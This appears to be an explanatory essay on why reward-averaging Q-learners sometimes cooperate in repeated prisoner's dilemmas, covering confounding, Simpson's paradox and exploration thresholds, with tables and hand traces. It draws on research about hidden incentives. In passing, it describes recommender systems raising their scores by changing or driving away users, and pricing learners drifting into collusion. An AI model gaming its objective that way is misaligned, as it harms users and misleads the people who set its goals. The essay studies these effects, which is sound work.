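# Cooperation and defection in learners that average past rewards: repeated games with hidden information

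## The game, the learner and what it cannot see

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment in which two colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners under questioning.

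Most research since then has concerned people, or idealised players who reason about each other. A very simple learning rule can also play the game. It keeps an average of the rewards that each action has brought and mostly takes the action with the higher average. Such a learner has no model of an opponent. Defection brings a higher reward in every round, and the learner often ends up defecting. In some repeated games, though, it settles on cooperation, and it can do so even if it gives no weight to future rewards. Whether it cooperates or defects depends on the payoffs, how it explores and what information it has.

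### The game in two numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs: R (reward) when both players cooperate (C), P (punishment) when both defect (D), T (temptation) for a player who defects alone, and S (sucker) for a player who cooperates alone. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

Two numbers are enough for a common special case, the donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, use to study reciprocity. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, where b > c > 0. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. Adding the same constant k to every payoff leaves the choice between C and D as it was, so the reward for one round is

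reward = (b if the other side plays C) − (c if the player plays C) + k

| Player's move | Other side's move | Usual name | Reward | With b = 1, c = 1/2, k = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | R | b − c + k | 0 |
| D | C | T | b + k | 1/2 |
| C | D | S | −c + k | −1 |
| D | D | P | k | −1/2 |

If the other player plays C, a player gets b − c + k from C and b + k from D. If the other player plays D, it gets −c + k from C and k from D. D is better by exactly c in both cases, so D strictly dominates C, and a player can work this out from its own payoffs alone. But if both players choose D, each gets k, which is b − c less than each would get if both cooperated.

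A prisoner's dilemma fits this form only if R + P = T + S, a condition LaPorte and colleagues call "equal gains from switching". Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S fail it, because switching to D gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10 satisfy it, with b = 11, c = 9 and k = −1. The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play that second game in the 1960s, and their results come up again below.

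### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a move made now can influence what the other player does later. This cannot sustain cooperation if both know that the game will last exactly n rounds. Both defect in the last round because there are no later moves to influence. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game instead continues after each round with some probability, no round is certain to be the last, so the argument does not apply. Mathematically, a continuation probability has the same effect as a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a reward for each round of delay.

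Cooperation can then be worthwhile, provided the other player reciprocates. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which plays C in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, and the entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. Playing C against tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by c at once and raises it by b one round later, with no further effect. So C is the better choice exactly when γb > c. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a player should cooperate with tit-for-tat if γ is above 1/2 and defect if it is below.

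Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a "folk theorem" according to which equilibria exist with any fraction of mutual cooperation from none to all. In every equilibrium with cooperation, the players put some weight on later rounds and at least one of them responds to what happened earlier. A player with γ = 0 gives later rounds no weight, so it gains nothing from having its cooperation returned.

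### A learner that keeps averages

A history-averaging learner stores an estimate of what each action earns, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses an action. Usually this is the greedy action, the one with the higher estimate at the moment.
2. It receives the reward for the round.
3. It moves the estimate for the action it took some way towards that reward, and leaves the other estimate alone.
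4. It starts again at step 1 with the new estimates.

If the learner always took the greedy action, it might never find out that the other one had become better, because it only updates the estimate for the action it takes. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, half of the random picks land on the greedy action, so the learner takes it in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%. The estimate for the greedy action therefore gets about nineteen times as many updates, and the other estimate can stay out of date for a long time.

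Step 3 comes in two main versions. In the first, the estimate is the plain average of all rewards the action has brought. If the learner has now taken the action N times and the newest reward is r, the update is

Q ← Q + (1/N)(r − Q)

The other version replaces 1/N by a fixed step size α:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

With a constant step size α, recent rewards count for more. The newest has weight α, and each earlier reward has 1 − α times the weight of the one after it. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes a model of this sort whose parameters, including a step size of 0.45, come from a study of people's individual choices. At that value, the last two payoffs make up about 70% of the estimate. In a plain average, early rewards count as much as recent ones, so after a thousand plays of an action, a new reward moves the estimate by only about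 a thousandth of the difference between them.

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989. In its general form, the algorithm adds γ times the best estimate for the next situation to each reward. When γ = 0, that term disappears, leaving the update above. A learner with γ = 0 is called myopic because it aims only for the current round's reward.

These averages can be trusted when each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution. The plain average then approaches the true mean as the number of plays grows, and exploration ensures that both actions are played enough, so the learner finds the better action and takes it in nearly every round. In a game, though, the reward also depends on the other side's move, and how often the other side plays C may change as the learner's behaviour changes. The reward distribution is then not fixed, so the guarantee does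 not apply.

### Hidden causes and misleading averages

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process. In each round the learner sees the state of the environment and acts, and the state and action together determine the probability of each reward and each next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the learner sees only an observation, which may contain little or no information about the state. A player that never sees the other side's move faces this second kind of problem, because the move affects its reward but the player has to choose without knowing it.

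Averages can mislead when something hidden affects the reward. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinic with two treatments. The patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The first treatment cures everyone below 0.4, and the second cures everyone below, say, 0.3. Given to all patients, the first would cure 40% and the second 30%. But the physicians give the first treatment only to patients of 0.8 and above, and the second to everyone else. None of the patients on the first treatment recover, because they are too old for either treatment to work, while 37.5% of those on the second do. Anyone who chooses by the average recovery rates in the clinic's records will pick the worse treatment.

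This is confounding. The patient's age influences both which treatment the patient gets and whether the patient recovers, so someone who compares averages mistakes the influence of age for an effect of the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. The records show how patients who happened to get each treatment fared, but the question was how patients would fare if someone gave it to them. Assigning treatments by coin flip would remove the problem, because age would then have no connection with treatment.

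Choosing its own actions, rather than learning from someone else's records, protects a learner from this only if its choices are unrelated to the hidden cause. An ε-greedy learner acts at random in a small share of rounds. In the rest, its action depends on its estimates, and in some games the hidden move does too.

### When the opponent is the learner's own last move

The simplest such game has only one player. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) set up a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous action. The rewards are those in the last column of the table: 0 for C after C, 1/2 for D after C, −1 for C after D and −1/2 for D after D. So b = 1 and c = 1/2. The game is a partially observable process whose state is the previous action and whose observation is empty.

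Playing this game is the same as playing an unseen tit-for-tat player, who copies the learner's previous move. Suppose a learner plays C, D, D, C. Tit-for-tat opens with C and then copies, so it plays C, C, D, D, and the learner's rewards are 0, 1/2, −1/2 and −1. In the own-past game with a starting state of C, the hidden moves and rewards are the same. The two games can differ only in the first round, because the own-past game can also start from D, while tit-for-tat always starts with C. After that, the learner's actions and rewards can't be used to distinguish them.

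In principle the hidden move is not even much of a secret. The four rewards are all different, so a learner that has just played C and received −1 could work out that it was facing D, and in the own-past game the hidden move is simply the last thing it did. The history-averaging learner makes no use of this. It adds the −1 to its estimate for C, and the circumstances in which the −1 arose are lost. (A learner that remembers the last round is a different case.)

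Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −1/2, so a learner that gave enough weight to future rewards would cooperate. A myopic learner has γ = 0, so the condition γb > c cannot hold and it should defect in every round. Averaging past rewards also seems to favor defection. If the hidden move were C half the time whatever the learner did, Q(C) would be −1/2, the midpoint of 0 and −1, and Q(D) would be 0, the midpoint of 1/2 and −1/2. Krueger and colleagues therefore expected a myopic learner to defect, and they used the game to check whether learners meant to ignore the future actually do so. They worried that systems such as news recommenders might raise their scores by changing their users instead of predicting them better.

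Erev and Roth call a learning model "foresight-free" if it does not account for the possibility that present choices change the environment. They write that such models predict falling cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas cooperation rises among people in fixed pairs. In a replication of Rapoport and Chammah's experiment, pairs who stayed together for 300 rounds cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50. When the experimenter re-matched the players at random after every round, the figure was 15%. Erev and Roth attribute the difference to reciprocation and teaching, which simple averaging leaves out.

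Some myopic averaging learners cooperate anyway, which is puzzling. With γ = 0, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of the 30 Q-learning runs by Krueger and colleagues in the own-past game. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners that also cooperate much of the time when the reward for joint cooperation is high enough. They have no memory of past play, so they cannot be retaliating. Erev and Roth may still be right about the experiments they discuss, where the cost of cooperating was 9/11 of the benefit, compared with 1/2 in the own-past game. But cooperation in a repeated game is not, by itself, evidence of foresight or reciprocity.

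The expectation is weak because it assumes that the hidden move is C half the time whatever the learner does. The learner's present and previous actions both come from the same pair of estimates, which usually change little from one round to the next. A phase is a stretch of rounds in which the greedy action stays the same. Nearly every C in a phase where C is greedy follows another C and earns 0, while most Ds in a phase where D is greedy follow another D and earn −1/2. The phase has the same role here as age had in the clinic, and an average that pools the two kinds of phase can make C look like the better action.

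Whether it does so in a particular case, and whether the effect lasts, takes more work to establish. For any learner of this kind the questions to ask are these:

1. What are b and c, and how much more often does the other side's C go with the learner's C than with its D? Is that enough to put Q(C) above Q(D)?
2. How do the estimates move over time when the hidden move is the learner's own past action, and do they stay where cooperation looks better?
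3. Does the same thing happen when the other side is also learning?
4. How does the learner explore, and would another exploration rule lead to a different result?
5. What can the learner see or remember of earlier rounds?
6. If it does cooperate, is that a mistake, and by whose standard?
7. What experiment would show that the explanation is right, and what would one change to get the other outcome?

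## Computing when cooperation looks better on average

Defection earns c more than cooperation in every round. C can still have the higher average reward for a learner, but only if the other side played C more often when the learner cooperated than when it defected, by a margin that depends on the payoffs.

### The condition Δ > c/b

Take a learner that keeps plain averages and has tried both actions at least once. Let p_C be the fraction of its C rounds in which the other side also played C, and p_D the fraction of its D rounds in which the other side played C. By the reward formula for the donation game, the averages are

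Q(C) = b·p_C − c + k

Q(D) = b·p_D + k

and the difference between them is

Q(C) − Q(D) = b(p_C − p_D) − c

The association Δ is p_C − p_D, so cooperation has the higher average exactly when

Δ > c/b

This condition follows from arithmetic on the learner's history, so it holds for any opponent and any exploration rule, after any number of rounds. For a learner with a constant step size, the fractions give more weight to recent rounds, and the condition holds once the starting values have little effect. In the own-past game c/b is 1/2, so the hidden move must be C at least 50 percentage points more often when the learner plays C. In Rapoport and Chammah's game c/b is 9/11, so the gap must exceed 82 points.

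Two histories can have the same number of matching moves but very different values of Δ. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies pairs of "bandit" learners, which choose repeatedly between actions of unknown value, and compares two histories of twelve rounds. The first has ten rounds of mutual cooperation, one round of each mixed outcome and no mutual defection. The second has five rounds of mutual cooperation, five of mutual defection and one of each mixed outcome. The moves match in ten rounds in both histories. In the first, the learner's only D met a C, so p_C is 10/11, p_D is 1 and Δ is slightly negative. When a learner has nearly always cooperated with a cooperator, its average rewards give it no reason to avoid D. In the second history, p_C is 5/6, p_D is 1/6 and Δ is 0.67.

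Since c/b is positive, C never has the higher average when Δ is zero or negative. Douglas and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every prisoner's dilemma.

One can also use the formulas in reverse to find Δ from a learner's estimates. In the own-past game, Q(C) = p_C − 1 and Q(D) = p_D − 1/2. Krueger and colleagues report that in the ten runs that ended in cooperation, both estimates stayed around −0.07. That makes p_C about 0.93 and p_D about 0.43, so Δ was about 0.50, about equal to c/b. In the runs that ended in defection, the estimates were about −0.92 for C and −0.45 for D. That makes p_C about 0.08 and p_D about 0.05, so Δ was only about 0.03.

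The learner's cooperation rate also follows from these numbers. The learner can't switch from C to D twice without switching back in between, so the number of Cs that follow a D and the number of Ds that follow a C differ by at most one. If 7% of the Cs followed a D and 43% of the Ds followed a C, the two counts agree only when C makes up about 86% of all rounds. Krueger and colleagues report a cooperation rate of 80 to 90% for the cooperating runs they plot.

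### Other payoffs, and a rule from biology

The condition relies on equal gains from switching. Without them, Δ alone does not determine which average is higher. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, if p_C = 0.95 and p_D = 0.5, the averages are 2.85 for C and 3 for D. If p_C = 0.5 and p_D = 0.05, they are 1.5 for C and 1.2 for D. Δ is 0.45 in both cases, but D looks better in the first and C in the second, because D gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

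Douglas and colleagues give a condition that covers all payoffs. Rescale them so that T = 1 and S = 0, and let m_C and m_D be the shares of the learner's C rounds and D rounds in which the other side made the same move. C has the higher average when

R·m_C + (1 − P)·m_D > 1

With equal gains from switching, R and P add up to 1 after rescaling, and the inequality turns into Δ > c/b.

Biologists know the simpler inequality as Hamilton's rule, which says that natural selection favours an altruistic behaviour if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the altruist and r their relatedness. Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that relatedness measures how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to meet a cooperator, so r is the same as Δ. He also shows that if b and c stand for the actual effects of switching from defection to cooperation,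 the rule can fail when the gains from switching are unequal, which is the difficulty in the example above.

In the biological models, each individual has a fixed type, and the association comes from who meets whom. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, for instance, defines an "index of assortativity" for players hard-wired to cooperate or defect, and connects it to kin selection, since relatives tend to share a type and to meet each other. A learner in the own-past game has neither relatives nor a fixed type, so its Δ must come from another source.

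### No association while the greedy action stays the same

Krueger and colleagues explain informally that an ε-greedy policy correlates the present action with the previous one "so long as the policy did not just change". The rewards for C after C and for D after D therefore get more weight in the averages, and Q(C) can catch up with Q(D).

This is right about the learner's history as a whole but not about any single phase. Suppose C is the greedy action and ε = 0.1. The learner plays C with probability 0.95 in each round, and it makes a fresh random draw every time. Whether it now plays C or D, the chance that its previous action was C is 0.95. Pairs of consecutive Cs are very common, but only because Cs are common. Knowing the present action tells one nothing about the previous one, so Δ = 0 and D leads by the full c:

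Q(C) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05

Q(D) = 0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × (−1/2) = 0.45

When D is the greedy action, both averages are lower by 0.9 and the gap is the same:

Q(C) = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95

Q(D) = 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.95 × (−1/2) = −0.45

These are expected values. Over a short phase with only a handful of exploratory moves, luck can produce some association in either direction.

During a C phase, D after D gets no extra weight. Most Ds in that phase follow a C and earn 1/2, the best reward in the game. D gets a bad average only if the learner has also spent time in a D phase. The correlation between consecutive actions therefore depends on the policy change that Krueger and colleagues set aside as an exception. If the greedy action never changed, consecutive actions would remain uncorrelated. It has to change occasionally, but not so often that the previous action usually comes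 from a different phase.

### Pooling the phases

The learner now spends 2,000 rounds in long C phases and 2,000 in long D phases, still with ε = 0.1. The table gives the expected counts, ignoring the few rounds in which the greedy action switches.

| | C rounds | of which after C | Average for C | D rounds | of which after C | Average for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C phases | 1,900 | 1,805 | −0.05 | 100 | 95 | 0.45 |
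| D phases | 100 | 5 | −0.95 | 1,900 | 95 | −0.45 |
| All rounds | 2,000 | 1,810 | −0.095 | 2,000 | 190 | −0.405 |

D's average reward is 0.5 higher than C's within both the C phases and the D phases, but C's average is 0.31 higher over all rounds. This happens because both actions earn much more in a C phase than in a D phase, and 95% of the Cs occur in C phases while 95% of the Ds occur in D phases. Over all rounds p_C is 0.905 and p_D is 0.095, so Δ is 0.81, well above the required 1/2.

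Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* recounts a well-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the early 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applications and 35% of female applications, but the department-level figures showed no bias against women. More of the women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. The paradox also occurs in the evolution of cooperation. In a model in *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*, one strain of microbes loses share to another within every group. But the groups where it is more common at the start grow larger, and after the groups mix, its share of the whole population has risen.

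The phases need not come from learning. Douglas and colleagues construct two players who each independently play C with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. Δ is zero within the even rounds and within the odd rounds. Over all rounds, p_C is 0.83 and p_D is 0.52, so Δ is about 0.31. In a donation game with c/b below this value, C would have the higher average reward for both players.

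Comparing different learners can have the same effect as comparing different periods. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Krueger and colleagues applied it to the own-past game with γ = 0, and cooperation appeared even when copying happened after every round, so that selection depended only on the latest reward. They propose, as one mechanism, that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and so has a higher reward. D is still better by c for any given learner, but a population with both habitual cooperators and habitual defectors is a mixture, like a history with phases of cooperation and phases of defection.

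### The phase as a common cause

The causal structure of one round of the own-past game looks like this:

```
          phase (greedy action)
            /             \
           v               v
   learner's action    hidden move
           \               /
            v             v
                reward
```

The phase affects the present action and also the hidden move, which is the previous action. The present action and the hidden move both affect the reward. The present action does not affect the hidden move, which is already set when the learner acts. If someone intervened to change the present action from D to C, the hidden move would stay the same and the reward would fall by c.

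This is the difference between seeing and doing from the clinic example. In the notation of *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), do(a) stands for setting the action to a. With E for the average, the two comparisons in the donation game are

E[reward | do(C)] − E[reward | do(D)] = −c

E[reward | C] − E[reward | D] = bΔ − c

So confounding shifts the comparison by exactly bΔ. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, make the same distinction for organisms. They imagine switching a randomly chosen selfish organism to altruism while leaving its partner unchanged. If payoffs are additive, the organism's own payoff falls by the cost of altruism, however closely related partners in the population are.

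A bias does not always change which action looks better. In a casino example by Bareinboim and colleagues, each of two slot machines pays out 30% of the time to players who choose a machine at random, but only 15% of the time to gamblers who follow their own inclinations. The gamblers' records underestimate both payout rates by the same amount, so they still correctly show that the machines are equally good. For the averaging learner, the hidden move raises the average reward for cooperation relative to defection, and cooperation looks better once this shift is larger than c.

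The learner gets some sound evidence from its exploratory rounds, where it picks the action at random and the phase has no influence on the choice. Of the 4,000 rounds in the table, 400 are exploratory, with 200 Cs and 200 Ds. The hidden move is C in half of each, and the averages are −0.5 for C and 0 for D. Krueger and colleagues expected defection because of these values. But the learner averages its exploratory and greedy rounds together, and the exploratory ones make up only a tenth of each estimate. The rest of the estimate for C comes from greedy rounds in C phases, which average −0.05, and the rest of the estimate for D comes from greedy rounds in D phases, which average −0.45.

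Sellers who ignore a competitor's price can make a similar error. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate two sellers, each of whom faces a demand of

2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price) + noise

An "oblivious" seller fits a line to its own prices and sales only. By standard regression algebra, it will find a slope of −1 + 0.4s, where s is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. This s plays the role of Δ. If s = 0, the seller finds the true slope of −1, and two such sellers settle at the competitive price of about 1.56. If the two prices always moved by the same amount, s would be 1 and the slope −0.6. The seller would then underestimate how sensitive demand is to its price, and the price that seemed best would be 2.08, the same as a cartel would choose.

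*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) has a general result for sellers who can't see each other's prices. If their price experiments are positively correlated, learning can lead to prices above the competitive level, while uncorrelated experiments lead to the competitive outcome. Wu and Zeevi find that oblivious sellers reach competitive prices if they keep experimenting at a steady rate. When the experiments shrank over time, simulations with identical set-ups ended at different prices, with one near the competitive price, another near the cartel price and a third in between.

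### How large the association can get

In the table, the two kinds of phase had equal shares. A short calculation gives Δ for other shares and exploration rates. The derivation is original, not a published result, and assumes only that actions within a phase are independent.

Let A be 1 when the learner plays C and 0 when it plays D, and let X be defined the same way for the hidden move. Then Δ equals the covariance of A and X divided by the variance of A, which is also how Okasha and Martens define relatedness. Let λ be the share of rounds that fall in C phases, and let u = (1 − ε)².

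1. The chance of a C is 1 − ε/2 in a C phase and ε/2 in a D phase. The gap between them is 1 − ε.
2. A and X are independent within a phase, so their covariance comes entirely from this gap. It is (1 − ε)² × λ(1 − λ), or uλ(1 − λ).
3. The variance of A has a part from random picks within phases, (ε/2)(1 − ε/2), which equals (1 − u)/4. It has another part from the difference between phases, uλ(1 − λ).

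Dividing one by the other gives

Δ = uλ(1 − λ) / [(1 − u)/4 + uλ(1 − λ)]

This is largest at λ = 1/2, where Δ = u. There is a simple reason for that maximum. u is the probability that neither the present action nor the previous one was a random pick, and a random pick in either place breaks the link between them. Cooperation can therefore look better only if (1 − ε)² > c/b, which means

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

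In the own-past game the threshold is about 0.29. A learner that explores more than that will find D better on average, whatever mixture of phases it has been through. The same threshold appears in the two-learner model of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) draws three conditions from earlier work on learners without memory: the exploration rate is low, a learner updates only the action it takes, and the players often choose the same action.

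Below the threshold, C looks better as long as neither kind of phase is too rare. Solving Δ > c/b for λ gives the limits

λ = 1/2 ± 1/2 × √(1 − [c/(b − c)] × [(1 − u)/u])

| ε | Largest possible Δ | C looks better if c/b = 1/2 and λ is between | C looks better if c/b = 9/11 and λ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.005 and 0.995 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 and 0.97 | 0.14 and 0.86 |
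| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.06 and 0.94 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.17 and 0.83 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | never | never |

There is an upper limit because too much time in C phases makes cooperation look worse. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.95, D phases are so rare that they supply only half of the Ds. The rest are exploratory moves in C phases, which earn 0.45 on average. This raises Q(D) to 0, while Q(C) is about −0.05. At the other end, with λ = 0.05, half of the Cs come from D phases and earn −0.95 on average, so Q(C) is −0.5 and Q(D) is about −0.45.

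At the upper limit for ε = 0.1, where λ is about 0.94, both estimates equal −0.053 and the learner plays C in 89% of rounds. The cooperating runs of Krueger and colleagues had estimates of about −0.07, which correspond to 86%, close to the 89% above. Frequent switching between phases would explain a difference in this direction, because it produces more Cs that follow a D.

### Where the calculation needs long phases

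The condition Δ > c/b needs no assumption about phases, and neither does the independence of the random draws while the greedy action stays the same. Long phases matter in step 2, which takes the previous action to belong to the same phase as the present one. In the first round of every phase this is false. If phases last L rounds on average, the covariance falls from uλ(1 − λ) to about

u[λ(1 − λ) − 1/(2L)]

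With equal shares, Δ becomes u(1 − 2/L). At ε = 0.1 it still exceeds 1/2 if phases average six rounds or more, so phases don't have to be very long. The requirement becomes stricter towards the limits of the range, and with λ = 0.9 phases must average about 32 rounds. The correction is approximate because it treats the timing of a switch as unrelated to the action just taken, whereas a switch actually happens when the latest reward moves one estimate past the other.

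The formula with a single λ also requires plain averages. With a constant step size, the two estimates cover different stretches of time. In a C phase with ε = 0.1, the last twenty Cs go back about 21 rounds and the last twenty Ds about 400. Let w_C be the weighted share of the C estimate that comes from C phases, and w_D the corresponding share for the D estimate. Then

Δ = (1 − ε)(w_C − w_D)

Partway through a C phase that follows a long D phase, w_C is near 1 while w_D is still near 0. Δ can then approach 1 − ε, or 0.9, compared with a maximum of 0.81 for plain averages. Δ does not stay that high, because each exploratory D in the C phase earns a high reward and raises w_D.

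Finally, λ and L result from the learning itself, and exploration affects them. In the simulations of *Learned Collusion* (2023), Q-learners whose random payoffs rose and fell together alternated between mostly cooperative and mostly defective phases. More exploration shortened the cooperative phases but did not make the defective ones easier to leave, so a higher ε can reduce λ as well as u. Even below the threshold, a learner may never reach a mix of phases in which C looks better, or may not stay in one. Krueger and colleagues used an ε of 0.1, far below 0.29, and 20 of their 30 learners still ended up defecting.

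## Following the estimates when the opponent is the learner's own past

Krueger and colleagues ran thirty Q-learners in the own-past game, all with the same payoffs, exploration rate and starting estimates. Only their random draws differed, yet ten ended up cooperating and twenty defecting. For C to have the higher average, a learner's history must satisfy Δ > c/b. To see why only some learners get such a history, we have to follow the estimates from round to round.

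### A test of whether a learner ignores the future

Machine-learning methods usually assume that an algorithm has no influence on the data it will receive, but a news recommender does, because the articles it shows change what users like and which users stay. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. The idea goes back to a workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. If a crash-prediction system learns from summer data and is then used in snow, its inputs have shifted, but the system did not cause the shift. Some self-caused shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted collision. The troublesome case is a recommender that raises its score by driving away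 the users who are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable in real applications to penalise every unwanted way of scoring well, so they ask instead whether a learner picks up the incentive at all. An incentive for a behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would raise the score. It is "revealed" to a learner that, with unlimited capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" from one that would not. Changing the users raises the score only later, so a learner with γ = 0 should have no reason to do it.

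The own-past game checks this in the simplest possible setting. Playing C lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1, so the only incentive to cooperate lies in the future. A learner passes the test if it defects and fails if it plays C more often than D. Constant defection therefore passes, even though it earns less than constant cooperation. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, calls the property being tested "consequence-blindness" and describes the failure of myopic Q-learning as surprising.

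### The thirty runs

The learners kept plain averages, with γ = 0 and ε = 0.1, and played 3,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one invented memory of having defected after a defection, so that Q(D) began at −1/2. They also set the starting state to C instead of choosing C or D with equal probability. Without a start of this kind, every learner learned to defect.

| | Runs | Q(C) at the end | Q(D) at the end | Share of C |
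|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | 10 | about −0.07 | about −0.07 | 80 to 90% in the plotted runs |
| Defecting | 20 | about −0.92 | about −0.45 | about 5%, from exploration |

In the plots, Q(C) and Q(D) stay close together throughout the cooperating runs, while Q(C) falls away from Q(D) in the defecting runs. Krueger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 rounds and still found persistent cooperation, though they note that they have not proved it is permanent.

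Thirty runs give only a rough idea of how common cooperation is, with the usual confidence interval for the true share running from about a fifth to a half. Later discussions have mostly cited the result without repeating the experiment. *Non-myopia stories*, a post on how AI systems might come to care about more than the current training episode, mentions it in a single added sentence. The post on consequence-blindness suggests fine-tuning a language model with a myopic reward in the same game but reports no runs.

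### Two starts traced by hand

The split can be reproduced by hand. Suppose Q(C) starts at 0 and ties go to C. The learner first plays C, because 0 is above −1/2. It earns 0, because the starting state is C, and keeps cooperating until exploration makes it play D. That happens with probability 0.05 in each round, so the number of cooperative rounds before the first D is random.

In the first trace, twenty cooperative rounds come before the exploratory D.

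| Round | Action | Previous action | Reward | Q(C) | Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | C | C | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 21 | D (exploratory) | C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | C (tie) | D | −1 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 23 | D | C | 1/2 | −0.048 | 0.167 |
| 24 | D | D | −1/2 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 25 | D | D | −1/2 | −0.048 | −0.100 |
| 26 | C | D | −1 | −0.091 | −0.100 |
| 27 | C | C | 0 | −0.087 | −0.100 |

The learner is cooperating again by round 26 and will keep cooperating until the next exploratory D. In the second trace, the first exploratory D comes after only two cooperative rounds.

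| Round | Action | Previous action | Reward | Q(C) | Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | C | C | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | D (exploratory) | C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | C (tie) | D | −1 | −0.333 | 0 |
| 5 | D | C | 1/2 | −0.333 | 0.167 |
| 6–14 | D | D | −1/2 each | −0.333 | falls to −0.333 |
| 15 | C (tie) | D | −1 | −0.500 | −0.333 |
| 16 | D | C | 1/2 | −0.500 | −0.269 |
| 17 on | D | D | −1/2 each | −0.500 | falls towards −0.500 |

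At first, both learners receive the same rewards in the same order, but they differ in how much a −1 lowers their average. Going back to C after a spell of defection always earns −1, because the first C follows a D. If a learner has already received twenty 0s, the −1 lowers its average by only about 1/20. If it has received only two, the average falls by 1/3, and the learner then defects ten times in a row before C looks as good as D again. When it tries C once more, it gets another −1.

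By the same arithmetic, cooperation recovers if at least 18 cooperative rounds precede the first D, assuming no further exploration interferes and ties go to C. With fewer, every return to C fails as in the second table, and Q(C) eventually reaches −1/2. The chance of at least 18 cooperative rounds is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, which is not far from the 10 in 30 that Krueger and colleagues observed.

The closeness of those two numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. If ties went to D instead, the learner would play D in round 22 of the first trace, Q(D) would fall sooner, and six cooperative rounds would be enough for the first recovery. The chance of that many is about 74%. The two traces above end the same way under either rule. Later exploratory moves can also undo a recovery or let a slowly failing learner recover. Still, the arithmetic shows that luck in the first few dozen rounds can decide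 the outcome, even among learners with the same rule and the same start.

It also explains the special start. Without the invented memory, both estimates would begin at 0. If D comes first, the learner soon stops gaining from it, and its first C then follows a D and earns −1, so Q(C) immediately drops to −1. If C comes first and the starting state is C, the estimates are still tied at 0. A learner that breaks ties at random will then usually try D within a round or two, long before it has built up enough 0s. The invented memory prevents this by starting D's estimate below C's. The starting state must also be C, since otherwise the first C would earn −1.

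### Why defection is nearly always final

A D earns −1/2 after a D and 1/2 after a C, so Q(D) stays above −1/2 once the learner has played a single D after a C. Q(C) can go lower. A C earns 0 after a C and −1 after a D, so Q(C) equals minus the share of Cs that followed a D. For C to become the greedy action again, more than half of all the learner's Cs must therefore have followed another C.

During a D phase, C earns 0 only if exploration picks it twice in a row. After any exploratory C, the learner picks C again in the next round with probability 0.05. Otherwise, at least one D comes before the next C, which then earns −1. Each reward for C is therefore independently 0 with probability 0.05 and −1 with probability 0.95.

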